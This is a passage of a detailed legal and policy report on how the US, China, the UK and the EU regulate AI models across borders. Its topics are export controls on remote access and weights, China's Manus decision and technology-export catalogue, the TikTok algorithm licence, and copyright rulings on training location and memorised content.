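One customer had already sued. Legion LegalTech, a US litigation software company with employees in Canada, had built its platform on Fable 5. On 23 June it asked a federal court in Washington to vacate the order. Legion argued that the order exceeded the Export Control Reform Act, according to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026). The Next Web (2026) reported that Legion also planned to ask for an injunction.

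No reported ruling in *Legion LegalTech v. United States* has decided whether remote access is an export. The withdrawal gave Legion most of what it wanted within a week, and courts usually dismiss a case once there is nothing left to order, unless the defendant stopped voluntarily and could easily start again. Legion could cite Lutnick's letter of 26 June to argue that this exception applies. Washington Examiner's *US releases Anthropic's Mythos model to companies and agencies after block* reported that he reserved the right in that letter to "reevaluate and adjust" the requirements.

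The Export Control Reform Act would also make a future lawsuit harder, because it exempts export decisions from the statute people normally use to challenge federal agencies in court. A company can still argue that the government acted outside its powers altogether or violated the Constitution, but it cannot win merely by showing that the decision was badly reasoned.

### Rules that may follow

The Remote Access Security Act, still a bill at the end of June 2026, would settle much of the argument by letting BIS regulate remote access to items that the regulations already cover. BIS would still have to decide which models to control and for whom.

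Nothing had replaced the Diffusion Rule's control on weights by that summer either. Mayer Brown suggests that BIS could put models with certain technical features into a temporary category on the control list, so that every developer would know what triggers a licence requirement. Kessler said in July that he expected more rules on releasing the most capable models, known as frontier models. For the time being, he pointed to an executive order of 2 June, under which developers can voluntarily give the government access to their models up to 30 days before release. The order states that it does not create any mandatory licensing.

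Developers may not feel free to decline. On 26 June OpenAI limited its new GPT-5.6 model to a small group of partners at the government's request, and reportedly received approval for a general release on 8 July. The administration finished its framework for such releases in August but did not publish it. The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that the threat of another export order makes the scheme voluntary in name only. The think tank is a consistent critic of the administration, but Kessler made a similar point to Congress, saying that companies now know BIS has "tools at our disposal" if they do not take part.

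The affiliates rule concerns who owns the recipient. Before September 2025, the Entity List generally restricted only the companies it named, so a listed company could often buy through an unlisted subsidiary. BIS then extended the restrictions to any company in which listed companies together own at least 50%. If two listed Chinese companies owned 30% and 25% of a data-centre operator in Singapore, the operator would face the same restrictions as its owners, even though it was not listed itself.

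BIS suspended the affiliates rule on 10 November 2025, after a trade agreement with China. The suspension was to last until 9 November 2026, after which the rule applies again unless BIS has extended the suspension. When the rule is in force, Tamarisk has to find out who owns the company that will hold its weights in Singapore. The rule depends on who owns the recipient, not on who owns the exporter or the weights.

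## How does China control AI technology held or run abroad?

China's technology-export law covers some transactions that US export rules do not. An American developer can assign its model weights to a foreign subsidiary without exporting anything, as long as no copy crosses the border. Chinese regulations treat such an assignment as an export, and also a licence to use the technology abroad. In April 2026, China ordered the reversal of Meta's purchase of the AI company Manus, even though Manus had moved from China to Singapore the year before.

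### Manus moves to Singapore

Manus is an AI agent, a program that carries out multi-step tasks with little supervision. Its Chinese parent company, Butterfly Effect, released it by invitation only in March 2025, and some invitees resold their codes. Geopolitechs' *NDRC's Manus Decision and China's CFIUS* recounts an early dispute over whether Manus was a real technical advance or a clever combination of other companies' models and tools. The company never disclosed enough to settle the dispute.

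The more Manus relied on other companies' models, the fewer weights it had of its own. Its main assets were probably the software that directs the models and the know-how of the people who wrote it. The case is therefore better evidence of how China treats know-how and staff than of how it treats weights.

In April 2025 Butterfly Effect raised about $75 million from investors led by Benchmark, an American venture capital firm, at a valuation of roughly $500 million. By June, Chinese media had reported that the company was moving its headquarters to Singapore and shrinking its team in China. On 29 December Manus announced that it was joining Meta. The companies did not publish the price, which most press estimates put between $2 billion and $3 billion.

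American investment rules gave companies like Manus a reason to leave China. Since January 2025, the United States has restricted Americans' investments in Chinese companies that develop certain AI systems. According to Morgan Lewis' *The Manus Decision* (2026), investors often respond by asking that key staff leave China and that the company stop serving Chinese customers, for example by blocking Chinese internet addresses and removing the Chinese-language version of its product. Some contracts also require the company to buy back the investors' shares if a regulator acts against it.

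A Chinese official could see the same steps as a plan to take the technology out of the country. Researchers at Fudan University's development institute called the method "bath-style" expansion abroad, meaning that a company washes off its Chinese origin before a sale. Rong (2026) reports the phrase in *跑不了了，中国“AI禁令”震动全球*, an article in the Chinese magazine *Southern Window*, and calls the Singapore company a shell.

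By Rong's own account, Manus moved its headquarters and core employees to Singapore. If that is right, it is unfair to call Manus in Singapore a "shell". Apple Sales International's head office, by contrast, had no employees. Under a substance test like the one in international tax rules, Manus in Singapore would have had a reasonable claim to its profits.

### The order of April 2026

China's commerce ministry announced in January 2026 that it and other agencies would examine the sale of Manus. It mentioned the rules on export controls, technology transfer and outbound investment. In late March, several international news organisations reported that China had stopped some Manus executives from leaving the country.

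On 27 April the National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), China's economic planning agency, published a one-sentence decision prohibiting the foreign acquisition of the "Manus project" and requiring the parties to unwind the deal. According to Rong, Manus announced in August that it had ended the arrangement with Meta and was an independent company again.

The NDRC acted under China's investment security review, which examines foreign investments that may affect national security, and not under any of the rules that the commerce ministry mentioned. The current measures date from January 2021 and cover defence, energy, infrastructure and "important information technology". Geopolitechs compares the procedure to CFIUS, the US committee that reviews foreign investments, but describes the Chinese version as more flexible and less transparent.

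An investor can come under the review without buying a majority of the shares. Influence over a company's staff, finances or technology, through a contract or a board seat, may be enough. Published prohibitions are rare because companies often consult officials before filing, and change or abandon deals that look likely to fail. If the parties do not file, officials can still investigate after the sale.

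Morgan Lewis gives two practical reasons for using the security review instead of export controls. China's list of controlled technologies did not specifically cover AI agents or large language models, and the review does not require officials to identify a listed technology. The review also allows the government to reverse a completed sale.

Reversing the sale of Manus did not necessarily put things back as they were in December 2025. Meta could return the shares and delete its copies of the software, but its engineers would keep anything they had learned from their new colleagues in the four months between the announcement and the order.

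### Did origin outweigh domicile?

Morgan Lewis draws the principle of "origin over domicile" from the case. On this reading, the NDRC looked at where Manus had developed the technology, where the engineers had gained their expertise and how the intellectual property had left China, and ignored the holding companies in the Cayman Islands and Singapore.

This inference is plausible, but the published sentence contains no reasons, and a narrower explanation would also fit the facts. China's measures apply to both direct and indirect foreign investment in China. If Manus still had a subsidiary, staff or other assets there, Meta's purchase of the parent company was an indirect investment in China, and the NDRC could rely on ordinary territorial authority. The NDRC would need to base its authority on Chinese origin only if Manus had nothing left in China.

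Accounts differ on how much of Manus remained in China. According to Morgan Lewis, Manus had dissolved its original Chinese company before the sale. Geopolitechs mentions only a smaller team in China. Meta told reporters in December 2025 that Manus would end its services and operations in China after the deal, which suggests it still had some.

The NDRC may instead have objected to how Manus left China in 2025. The January announcement suggests this, because it mentioned technology transfer and outbound investment. But the government has published no finding that Manus broke the rules on either, and it is unclear which export licence Manus should have obtained, since the controlled list had no entry for agents.

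Diplomacy may also have influenced the decision. It came shortly before a planned visit by President Trump, while China and the United States were negotiating over mutual investment.

It is still sensible to assume that a company with recent Chinese origins will remain under China's authority after moving its headquarters. The Manus founders had gone further than Apple ever did by moving the rights, the management and the core staff. But we cannot tell from one unexplained decision how far that authority extends, for example to a company whose founders left ten years ago or one that had rewritten all of its software abroad.

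Morgan Lewis argues that the decision could also lead US officials to apply their restrictions on investment in Chinese AI to companies that have moved abroad. If China can still cancel a company's sale, officials may conclude that the company never really left. The firm cites no case in which they have done so. If they did, a company's efforts to attract American investment could lead to its losing access to that investment.

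### Beijing's leverage

A legal claim over a Singapore company would have achieved little if the people involved could ignore it. Morgan Lewis suggests that China's power to enforce such an order is proportional to the remaining ties to China. These include the founders' personal and family connections, the company's remaining employees and data, and the buyer's own business there.

Meta had a lot of Chinese revenue to lose. China blocks Facebook and Instagram, but Chinese companies use them to advertise to customers abroad. In its annual report for 2024, Meta attributed $18.35 billion of revenue to China, about 11% of its total and perhaps six times the price of Manus. The reported travel bans put more direct pressure on the executives.

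Singapore had little part in this because China's order applied to the buyer and the seller, who could reverse the deal without any action by a Singaporean court or regulator. Courts generally refuse to enforce another country's regulatory orders, so the company's domicile would probably have protected it much better if the founders had had no relatives in China and the buyer had had no customers there.

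### The technology-export catalogue

Less than six months after the order, China proposed to fill the gap that Morgan Lewis had identified in the controlled list. The commerce and science ministries maintain this list, the Catalogue of Technologies Prohibited or Restricted from Export. Geopolitechs' *MOFCOM Tightens Export Controls on Gallium Extraction and Battery Cathode Material Technologies* explains that companies may not export prohibited technologies, need a licence to export restricted ones, and can freely export unlisted ones but must register the contract.

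The regulations define a technology export as a transfer from China to another country through trade, investment or cooperation. The definition expressly covers assigning or licensing a patent, transferring a technical secret and supplying technical services. For a restricted technology, the exporter must also obtain a letter of intent from the government before starting substantive negotiations with a buyer. A Chinese company may therefore need government permission before it negotiates the kind of agreement that Apple's companies could simply sign to rearrange their rights.

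On 16 October 2026 the two ministries proposed to add 40 technologies to the catalogue. China's Ministry of Commerce (2026) published the proposal as Announcement No. 48 and invited comments until 15 November. Of the 40 technologies, 23 concern AI, including large models, agents and computing clusters, and the rest concern biomedicine and solar power. The ministries would prohibit the export of 14 of the 40 and restrict the export of the other 26.

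A ministry spokesperson gave misuse and loss of control as reasons for the AI entries. CCTV News' transcript, *商务部新闻发言人就修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》答记者问* (2026), includes examples of both prohibited and restricted exports. The draft would prohibit exports of technology that uses AI to generate and alter malicious code, and restrict exports of technology that uses AI to find software vulnerabilities. The restricted technology is close to what Amazon's researchers demonstrated with Anthropic's Fable 5 before the US order of June 2026.

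Other supporters emphasise economic advantage. Cui Fan, a professor of trade in Beijing, said regular updates would help stop other countries from "cherry-picking" China's most advanced technologies, according to Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026). Global Times is a state newspaper, and the experts in its article all support the proposal.

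### Which models would need a licence?

The draft would prohibit the export of large models that a developer has trained on China's "core data" and then used to provide a service. Chinese law uses that term for the data that most seriously affect national security and the economy. If the developer instead used "important data", a less sensitive category, the export would need a licence. The draft would also prohibit the export of high-performance agents built mainly for defence, critical infrastructure or core government work.

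For most commercial developers, the technical thresholds are more relevant. Rong lists the following conditions for a restricted technology.

| Technology | Proposed threshold |
| --- | --- |
| Large models | 10^26 computing operations, 2 trillion parameters, or a place in the world's top ten for capability |
| Planning by an agent | Chains of at least 20 subtasks, with 80% accuracy in dividing the task and 90% success on the subtasks |
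| Agents working together | At least 60 at once, taking no more than twice as long as a single agent, with 85% consistency |
| Use of tools | At least 200 outside tools, with the right choice 90% of the time and 90% success when combining three or more |
| Computing clusters | At least 10,000 accelerator chips |

A large model needs to meet only one of the three conditions. The computing threshold is the same as in the US AI Diffusion Rule. The ranking condition is more unusual, because a model could become restricted or unrestricted without changing. For example, if an American company releases a better model, the Chinese model in tenth place drops out of the top ten.

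The figures for agents would be open to dispute because an agent's success rate depends on which tasks its developer tries. The same program could score above or below 90% unless the ministries specify a test. The developer also makes the first judgement, since the spokesperson said exporters must decide for themselves whether the interim rules cover their technology.

By Rong's count, Moonshot AI's Kimi K3, Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Max and Baidu's ERNIE 5.0 all have more than 2 trillion parameters. DeepSeek-V4-Pro has 1.6 trillion but qualifies through its ranking. The draft excludes technology that is already public through open-source release or academic papers, so not all four would need a licence. DeepSeek has published its full weights, so the exclusion applies. ERNIE 5.0 is a closed model, so the exclusion would not cover it.

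The hardware entries cover designs and systems. A Chinese company could still sell finished AI chips abroad, but it might need a licence to transfer the design files. Rong expects that a company might also need a licence to supply the complete plans for a 10,000-chip data centre in the Middle East or South-East Asia, or to sell the source code of the software that manages one.

### Hosted access and overseas deployment

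For a developer with foreign customers, the most important part of the proposal is how it treats models used from abroad. According to the spokesperson, the test is whether a restricted technology moves from China to another country. The table applies the ministry's answers to a restricted model.

| What the Chinese developer does | Treatment under the draft |
| --- | --- |
| Answers foreign users through an API, app or website | Not an export of the model |
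| Supplies a lightweight version that runs on a user's device | Not an export of the model |
| Runs the model on its own cloud abroad | Export, with an automatic licence available |
| Installs the model in a foreign customer's data centre | Export that needs a licence |
| Publishes the weights for the first time | Export, with an automatic licence available |
| Passes on weights that are already public | Outside the catalogue |

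China's position is that remote use of a model does not count as exporting it, so a developer is not exporting its model when a lawyer in Canada sends questions to a server in Shanghai. For now, this position comes from a spokesperson's interview about a draft. The United States left the status of remote use unsettled when it withdrew its order against Anthropic.

The result changes if the developer puts a copy of the model on a server in Singapore to make its answers faster. The lawyer's questions are still not exports, but the developer exports the model when it sends the copy. If the developer owns and runs the cloud there, it can expect an automatic licence, which the ministry says will take little more than a filing. If it gives the copy to a Singaporean bank to run in the bank's own data centre, the ministry would probably examine the application more closely.

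Under the draft, who holds a copy therefore matters more than where it is. China would accept copies abroad more readily if a Chinese company keeps possession of them. Lightweight versions are an exception, since a user with a copy on a laptop has possession of it. The spokesperson did not explain this exception, but the ministry may assume that a version small enough for a laptop has lost whatever made the original worth controlling.

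The exclusion for hosted access fits the economic argument for the catalogue better than the safety argument. A foreign criminal could use a restricted model over the internet to look for vulnerabilities without the developer having exported it. A foreign competitor could also train its own model on the restricted model's answers. The draft would make it harder for foreigners to acquire the technology but do little to stop them from using it, so any control on use would have to come from other laws or from the developer.

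### Registration since October

Companies do not have to wait for the final catalogue before they have a new duty. Since 16 October 2026 they have had to register before they export any of the 40 technologies, and the duty lasts until the revised catalogue takes effect. It also covers exports that were already under way on that date. Under the commerce ministry's announcement, a company must register in these cases:

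- It transfers ownership of the technology abroad, for example by assigning intellectual property.
- It licenses technology in China for use abroad.
- The owner or actual controller of technology in China becomes a foreign party.
- The ministry specifically tells it to register.

Suppose Tamarisk, the invented AI developer, had its parent company, engineers and servers in Hangzhou instead of the United States. If the parent assigned the weights to Tamarisk Ireland, it would have to register the transfer, even if every copy stayed on the same disk. If it kept ownership and licensed the Irish company to use the weights in Europe, it would have to register the licence.

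The change-of-control condition also applies to owners higher up the corporate group. If an American company bought the shares of Tamarisk Hangzhou's parent in the Cayman Islands, Tamarisk Hangzhou could keep both the title and the weights, but the model's actual controller would now be foreign. This look-through rule covers the kind of transaction that Meta made with Manus, at least if the technology is still in China at the time.

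To register, the company reports who will receive the technology, in which country, for what purpose and at what price. The announcement does not require the company to wait for approval, but the ministry learns about the deal before it happens and could then use another power, such as the investment security review.

Within six days, DeepSeek and MiniMax, another Chinese developer, had registered the open-source release of models and their licensing abroad, according to Yicai's *DeepSeek、MiniMax已完成开源和海外授权使用* (2026). MiniMax told the Hong Kong stock exchange that its registration covered some models it had recently released and some it expected to release, according to Yicai's *MINIMAX：完成若干近期已发布及预期将发布的模型的开源及海外授权使用所需的商务部技术出口登记手续* (2026).

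MiniMax's filing also shows how the exclusion for public technology works. The catalogue does not cover a model that is already open, but a developer apparently has to register before publishing one. The ministry therefore gets notice of each major release before the weights become impossible to recall. These are easy cases because the ministry has said it wants to encourage open-source AI. The sale of a closed model to an American company would be a much harder case.

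### People and shares

The catalogue applies to technology, and engineers can carry a good deal of it in their heads. If a team leaves Hangzhou with no files and rebuilds its product in Singapore, it may be hard to say what the team exported or when. None of the registration conditions specifically mentions staff who emigrate.

The State Council, China's cabinet, has separate rules on outbound investment that took effect on 1 July 2026. According to Rong, these rules govern what companies do, including the movement of their people and shares, while the catalogue determines which technologies count as core national assets. In the Manus case, the outbound-investment rules would more naturally cover the creation of a Singapore company and the transfer of the business to it, and the catalogue would apply to the software that went with the business.

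China has also considered intervening earlier. Geopolitechs cites a Bloomberg report of 24 April 2026 that officials might require leading technology companies, including AI start-ups, to get approval before accepting American investment. Under such a rule, Butterfly Effect might have needed permission for Benchmark's investment in April 2025, before the company moved to Singapore and eight months before Meta announced its offer.

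The timing of these controls matters because an order to unwind a sale comes after the staff have moved and the buyer has seen the software, and enforcing it depends on whatever leverage China still has. A rule on the first foreign investment or first transfer of rights applies earlier, while the founders, servers and company are still in China.

### The TikTok licence

US law required TikTok's owner, ByteDance, to give up control of the American app, a demand Manus never faced. But Chinese law restricted the export of the algorithm that made the app valuable. The deal completed in January 2026 separated ownership of the algorithm from its day-to-day operation.

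In 2020, during an earlier American attempt to force a sale of TikTok, China added "personalized information push services technology based on data analysis" to its export-control catalogue to cover recommendation algorithms, according to Morgan Lewis. ByteDance then needed a licence from Beijing to sell TikTok's algorithm to an American company.

The US restriction came from the 2024 Protecting Americans from Foreign Adversary Controlled Applications Act, which threatened to ban TikTok unless ByteDance divested the American business. Under the act, a company is controlled by a foreign adversary if people or companies based in China own at least 20% of it, or if it is subject to their direction. The president must also find that the divestiture rules out any continuing "operational relationship" with the former owner, including cooperation on the recommendation algorithm.

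A new joint venture took over TikTok's American user data, algorithm and content moderation. The software company Oracle, the investment firm Silver Lake and the Abu Dhabi investment company MGX each own 15%. ByteDance owns 19.9%, just under the statutory limit. The joint venture retrains the algorithm on American users' data, and the algorithm runs in Oracle's US cloud. ByteDance reportedly keeps the intellectual property in the original algorithm and licenses it to the joint venture.

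The licence let China avoid a sale of the algorithm, because ByteDance remained the owner. Beijing's approval still mattered, since a licence for use abroad is an export of technology. In September 2025, a senior official of China's internet regulator described the outline as a licence of the algorithm and other intellectual property. For the United States, the American company would hold the copy in use and have the power to change it. President Trump found the same month that the plan met the statute's requirements.

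The TikTok licence resembles Apple's arrangement, except that the American company receives the rights instead of granting them. Like Apple Inc., ByteDance kept legal title at home and gave a company abroad rights to the technology in that company's territory. But Apple's engineers continued to run the technology after the contract, whereas the TikTok licence was meant to stop ByteDance's engineers from doing so.

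### Who controls the algorithm?

Critics doubt that the licence achieved this. John Moolenaar, the Republican chairman of the US House committee on competition with China, warned in September 2025 that a licensing deal could leave the new company dependent on ByteDance's algorithm and allow continued Chinese influence. The statute partly supports this objection, because licensing the algorithm that worried Congress from ByteDance looks like a continuing relationship, however the joint venture's shares are divided.

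The government could answer that the statute prohibits cooperation in operating the algorithm, and that ByteDance does not operate it. On this view, the joint venture has a licensed copy, changes it as it likes and needs nothing further from ByteDance.

Which description is right depends on terms that the companies have not published, and can't be determined from ByteDance's 19.9% stake. If ByteDance has to supply updates, its engineers still influence what Americans see. If ByteDance can end the licence after a dispute, it has leverage without touching the software. If the joint venture can keep its copy permanently and develop it alone, ByteDance's ownership of the software may amount to little more than a right to payment.

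Retraining also has limits as a safeguard. A recommendation algorithm consists of trained weights and the code that uses them. When the joint venture trains on American data, it gets new weights, and preferences that the old model learned from other data may disappear. But the code, the input signals and the training objective can all stay the same. Someone who suspected ByteDance of hiding a bias in the system would want Oracle to inspect these too, and the White House included outside monitoring of the software in the plan.

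ByteDance also kept parts of the American business, including advertising and online shopping. These depend on the same users and app, so the two companies have to coordinate even if they never discuss the algorithm.

Beijing accepted the export of a use licence for TikTok and refused the sale of Manus three months later. It may therefore tolerate licences that leave title in China, as the easy registration of MiniMax's foreign licences also suggests. But TikTok already had well over 100 million American users and faced a ban, so China had to choose between a licence and the loss of the American business, whereas it could prevent American ownership of Manus altogether.

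## Does it matter where a model was trained?

Stability AI is based in London but trained its image generator, Stable Diffusion, on Amazon's computers outside the United Kingdom. When Getty Images sued in London over the use of its photographs, it dropped its main claim because it could not show that any of the training had happened in the United Kingdom. Chinese developers have also trained models abroad, because there they could rent American chips that US export rules stopped them from buying. The legal effect of training abroad depends on whether a rule applies to the act of training, the company that trains or the finished model.

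### The training claim against Stability AI

Copyright is territorial, so British copyright law covers copying in the United Kingdom. Getty, which owns a large archive of photographs and film, alleged that Stability had copied millions of its images to train Stable Diffusion. Stability admitted using at least some of them, according to the law firm Milbank, but denied downloading or storing them in the United Kingdom. In late 2023 it asked the High Court of England and Wales to reject the training claim before trial, and the judge refused.

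Getty dropped the claim in its closing submissions in June 2025. According to Pinsent Masons' *Getty Images v Stability AI*, Getty said Stability had produced no witness who could explain the training from start to finish, "only evidence that these acts occurred outside the jurisdiction". Getty also dropped its copyright claim about the images Stable Diffusion generated, because Stability had blocked the relevant prompts.

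In December 2025, the High Court formally dismissed the claims that Getty Images had abandoned in *Getty Images (US), Inc & Ors v Stability AI Ltd* (2025). Mrs Justice Joanna Smith insisted that the order explain how the claims had ended, so that nobody could later suggest she had ruled on them. The case therefore left open whether it is lawful to train a model in Britain on copyright works without permission.

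AIPPI, an association of intellectual property lawyers, concluded that the choice of where to train a model is "of real importance" to whether the developer has infringed copyright. Before training starts, a developer can choose the country about as easily as it chooses a cloud provider. Stability did not have to move its headquarters or staff, and the outcome did not depend on why it used computers abroad.

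Training abroad does not remove a developer from copyright law altogether. Unlike Apple Sales International's head office, which was in no country, a training cluster is always in some country. The law firm Paul, Weiss reports that the judge saw evidence that Stability had trained on Getty's works, probably in the United States. American law would apply to copying there, and Getty has a separate lawsuit against Stability in California. A developer can still benefit from choosing where to train, because some countries have more generous exceptions to copyright than others.

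### Are the weights an infringing copy?

A second rule in British law deals with goods made abroad. A company can infringe copyright by importing an "infringing copy" into the United Kingdom, or by selling or distributing one in the course of business, if it knows or has reason to believe that the copy is infringing. Under section 27 of the Copyright, Designs and Patents Act 1988, an imported article counts as an infringing copy if making it in the United Kingdom would have infringed copyright. Someone who sells pirated discs in Britain therefore can't avoid British law just by having them pressed abroad.

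Getty argued that the same rule made Stable Diffusion an infringing copy wherever it had been trained, because training it in Britain would have involved copying Getty's photographs there. If the court had agreed, the location of the training would have mattered much less.

The judge accepted several steps of this argument. *High Court decision on the Getty Images (US) Inc. and Others* (Wilkins, 2025) explains that she agreed an "article" can be intangible, so the rule can apply to a model. According to Paul, Weiss, she treated the weights as imported because they were offered for download in the United Kingdom and then actually downloaded. She also found that if the model had been an infringing copy, Stability would have had reason to know it.

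But on 4 November 2025 she held that it was not. She reasoned that an infringing copy has to be a copy, so an article that has never contained a copy of a work cannot be an infringing copy of it. She relied on the principle in *Sony v Ball* that an article becomes an infringing copy when the copying takes place and stops being one when it no longer contains the copy. Stable Diffusion's weights had never contained copies of photographs, although the computers that trained it had.

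The evidence for this included a comparison of file sizes from an expert report, quoted by the Canadian lawyer Barry Sookman (2025). The image dataset takes up about 220 terabytes and the weights of the early versions of Stable Diffusion take up 3.44 gigabytes, so the dataset is about 64,000 times larger. The weights are therefore too small to contain all of the images, but a model could still have memorised a few hundred photographs that appeared many times in its training data.

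Getty did not claim that the weights included a reproduction of any of its works, and argued that it did not need to. The ruling supports the general statement that "weights are not copies" less strongly than it may seem, since neither side argued the opposite.

The judge's reading fits the word "copy" better. If any unlawful copying during production were enough, a car could be an infringing copy because its designers had used a pirated manual. But her reading leaves a gap. Even if a court later decided that training on photographs without permission infringes copyright in Britain, a developer could train abroad and supply the weights to British customers, provided the weights did not contain the photographs.

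The judge thought that reasonable lawyers could disagree on this issue, which no court had considered before and which she said could affect software more generally. In December 2025 she gave Getty permission to appeal on it. She refused Stability permission to appeal against her finding that some generated images had infringed Getty's trade marks by reproducing its watermarks.

Getty's appeal reached the Court of Appeal in 2026, according to Pinsent Masons' *Why Getty’s appeal won’t address all UK AI copyright questions*. The appeal concerns the import rule, so it cannot revive the claim about training. Stability has already retired every version of the model in the case, so the appeal matters mainly to other developers.

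### Memorised songs in Munich

A week after the Getty ruling, a German court reached a different result about a different kind of model. GEMA, a German society that collects royalties for songwriters, sued OpenAI over the lyrics of nine songs, including Kristina Bach's "Atemlos". GEMA had found that ChatGPT reproduced the lyrics, sometimes exactly and sometimes with small changes, in reply to simple requests such as asking for the chorus.

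On 11 November 2025 the Munich Regional Court held that OpenAI's models themselves contained reproductions of song lyrics. According to *Munich Regional Court upholds GEMA's claim against OpenAI* (Meese, 2025), the court compared the original lyrics with the models' answers and concluded that the models had memorised the lyrics. It did not need to know exactly which data OpenAI had used. OpenAI objected that ChatGPT only strings together probable words, but the court considered it irrelevant that a model stores lyrics as probability values, because a user can retrieve them.

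OpenAI also relied on an exception in EU copyright law for text and data mining, which allows automated analysis of large amounts of material. The court accepted that the exception could cover collecting lyrics and converting them into machine-readable text, but not that it covered reproducing them in the model during training.

The two judgments conflict less than their results suggest. Getty did not claim that Stable Diffusion contained its photographs, while GEMA could retrieve nine songs from the model in its case. An English court could apply Mrs Justice Smith's test to a model that had demonstrably memorised a song and find that it contained a copy. But she also described weights as purely the product of learned patterns, and a developer could use that description to make the argument the Munich court rejected, that even a memorised song is not stored in the weights.

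The difference is substantial for a developer whose model was trained abroad. If the weights contain a song, anyone who copies the model onto a German server also copies the song there. Peterka Partners, a law firm, noted that focusing on training would probably have led the court to American law. Before the full judgment was public, the firm inferred that the court had instead relied on the qualities of the finished model and its availability in Germany.

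The remedy was still partly territorial. The court ordered OpenAI not to store the lyrics on infrastructure in Germany, according to the case summary *GEMA v. OpenAI (Regional Court Munich I)*. Read literally, this order would allow OpenAI to serve German customers from another country. That would not be enough to comply with the whole ruling, because the court also prohibited OpenAI from reproducing the lyrics in ChatGPT's answers and held the company, not the user, responsible for answers to simple prompts. Each violation could bring a fine of up to €250,000.

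OpenAI's appeal is pending in Munich, but the EU Court of Justice may settle some of the same questions first in a Hungarian case (C-250/25) that the Munich judges mentioned. In a non-binding opinion, an adviser to the Court has suggested that Google could be liable when its Gemini model gives answers that infringe copyright, according to Law360's *AI Developers Get Warning Shot With EU Google Opinion*.

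### Recital 106 of the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act tries to make the place of training irrelevant in another way. Article 53 requires companies that offer general-purpose models in the EU to have a policy for complying with EU copyright law. The policy must cover "opt-outs", by which copyright owners exclude their works from commercial text and data mining. Recital 106, one of the explanatory paragraphs before the articles, says this duty applies regardless of where the copying for training took place, so that no company gains an advantage in the EU market by training under lower copyright standards elsewhere.

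Suppose a German photographer opts out, but Tamarisk, the invented AI developer, copies the photographs anyway to train a model. If Tamarisk offers the model in Germany, recital 106 suggests that it should have respected the opt-out, even if it did all the copying in Texas.

In *Nilsson* (1998), the EU Court of Justice held that the recitals in an EU law's preamble are not legally binding, and that nobody can rely on them to depart from the law's provisions. In later cases, including *Deutsches Milch-Kontor* (2005), the Court added that nobody can use them to interpret those provisions in a way clearly contrary to their wording. A court can, however, use a recital to choose between possible meanings of an article.

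Article 53 can be read in two ways. Tamarisk could argue that it needs a policy to comply with EU copyright law only where that law applies, and that the law does not apply to copying in Texas. The European Commission could answer that the article expressly requires companies to identify and respect opt-outs, and does not limit this to copying in Europe. The Commission's reading seems better, because it fits the wording and the recital supports it. Tamarisk's reading would also make the duty nearly meaningless for any developer that trains outside the EU.

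Even on the Commission's reading, the recital mainly changes what a regulator can demand and does not extend EU copyright to Texas. The duty is to have a policy, which the Commission enforces as a condition of offering the model in the EU. The photographer would not automatically gain a right to sue Tamarisk in Germany for the copying in Texas.

### Renting restricted chips outside China

With computing power, governments have been more concerned with who gets the resulting model than with what a developer copies during training. The United States restricts exports of the most advanced AI chips to China. Since October 2023 it has also required a licence to send them to a company elsewhere if that company or its ultimate parent is headquartered in China. A Chinese developer therefore can't avoid the requirement by having a Malaysian subsidiary buy the chips.

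A Chinese customer can rent the chips over the internet without owning or receiving any, for example from a Malaysian company that has no Chinese parent and lawfully bought them and installed them in its own data centre. BIS, the US export-control agency, had long treated remote use as outside its rules, so renting did not by itself require a licence.

In November 2025 the Financial Times reported that Alibaba and ByteDance were among the Chinese companies training their newest models in South-East Asian data centres owned and run by non-Chinese companies. Demand for these data centres had grown since April, when the United States restricted sales of the H20, a less powerful chip that Nvidia had designed for the Chinese market. DeepSeek was an exception and trained its models in China.

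As in Apple's structure, the company that owns the asset and the company that benefits from it are in different countries. But the Chinese developer needs no rights in the chips after training ends, because it keeps the weights and can copy them to China. The AI Diffusion Rule would have controlled some weights made abroad with American chips, but BIS does not enforce it.

### The guidance of May 2025

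BIS announced on 13 May 2025 that it would rescind the Diffusion Rule. The same day, it published a policy statement, not a new rule, on chips used to train AI models. The statement explained when existing restrictions on weapons of mass destruction and military intelligence could apply to training for companies headquartered in China or another country under a US arms embargo.

BIS described three situations in which a company might need a licence:

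- An exporter sends advanced chips to a foreign cloud provider, knowing that the provider will use them for such training.
- A cloud provider that already has the chips starts to use them for such training, which can count as an in-country transfer even though the chips stay in the same building.
- An American citizen or company supports such training, even if no item moves.

In each case, the company or person must also know that the model will serve a military-intelligence purpose or help with weapons of mass destruction. In US export law, "knowledge" includes awareness of a high probability that it will.

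The guidance therefore did not forbid Chinese companies from training models abroad. Suppose a data-centre operator in Malaysia rents American chips to a retailer from Hangzhou that wants to train a shopping assistant. The location of the retailer's headquarters would not by itself trigger this licence requirement. If the operator learned that the retailer was building the model for a Chinese intelligence agency, the operator might need a licence to continue, and so might an American engineer helping.

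This test is hard to apply to a general-purpose model. The same model might help both shoppers and intelligence analysts. Its developer may not know all of its customers when training starts, and the operator knows even less. A rule based on headquarters alone would be much easier to apply, but it would also stop a lot of harmless work.

Later measures have gone in different directions. In January 2026 BIS made it easier to export some chips to China, including Nvidia's H200, by replacing a presumption that it would refuse a licence with a case-by-case review. That rule did not address who trains on rented chips. The Remote Access Security Act would let BIS regulate the renting directly if it became law. The Commerce Department had already proposed in January 2024 that American cloud providers report foreign customers who train certain large models. That proposal was based on the customer's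 nationality, so it could cover a Chinese developer that used a data centre in Virginia.

### What each rule requires someone to prove

A rule about acts on a country's territory is the easiest of these to avoid, because a developer can train elsewhere before the rule applies. It is also hard to enforce, because the developer and its cloud provider usually hold the evidence. The table compares it with the alternatives.

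| Rule | Connecting factor | Main evidence |
| --- | --- | --- |
| British copyright in training | Where the copying took place | The developer's and cloud provider's records |
| German copyright in weights | A model available in Germany that contains the work | The model's answers |
| Copyright policy under the AI Act | An offer of the model in the EU | The developer's policy and how it follows it |
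| US guidance of May 2025 | The trainer's headquarters and the model's purpose | Company records and the customer's plans |

For more than two years, Getty pursued a claim that depended on the first kind of evidence, then dropped it. GEMA could prove its case by typing requests into ChatGPT.

A rule based on the trainer's headquarters doesn't depend on where training happens, so it still applies if the cluster moves from Malaysia to Indonesia. But a company can also move its headquarters, as Manus did, and the rule could then stop applying unless it also covers the company's owners or origins. A rule about the finished model applies after either move. However, a developer can train a model to refuse requests for lyrics, or block them with a filter, while the weights still contain the songs. Someone in GEMA's position would then need access to the weights or the training records, much as Getty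 did.

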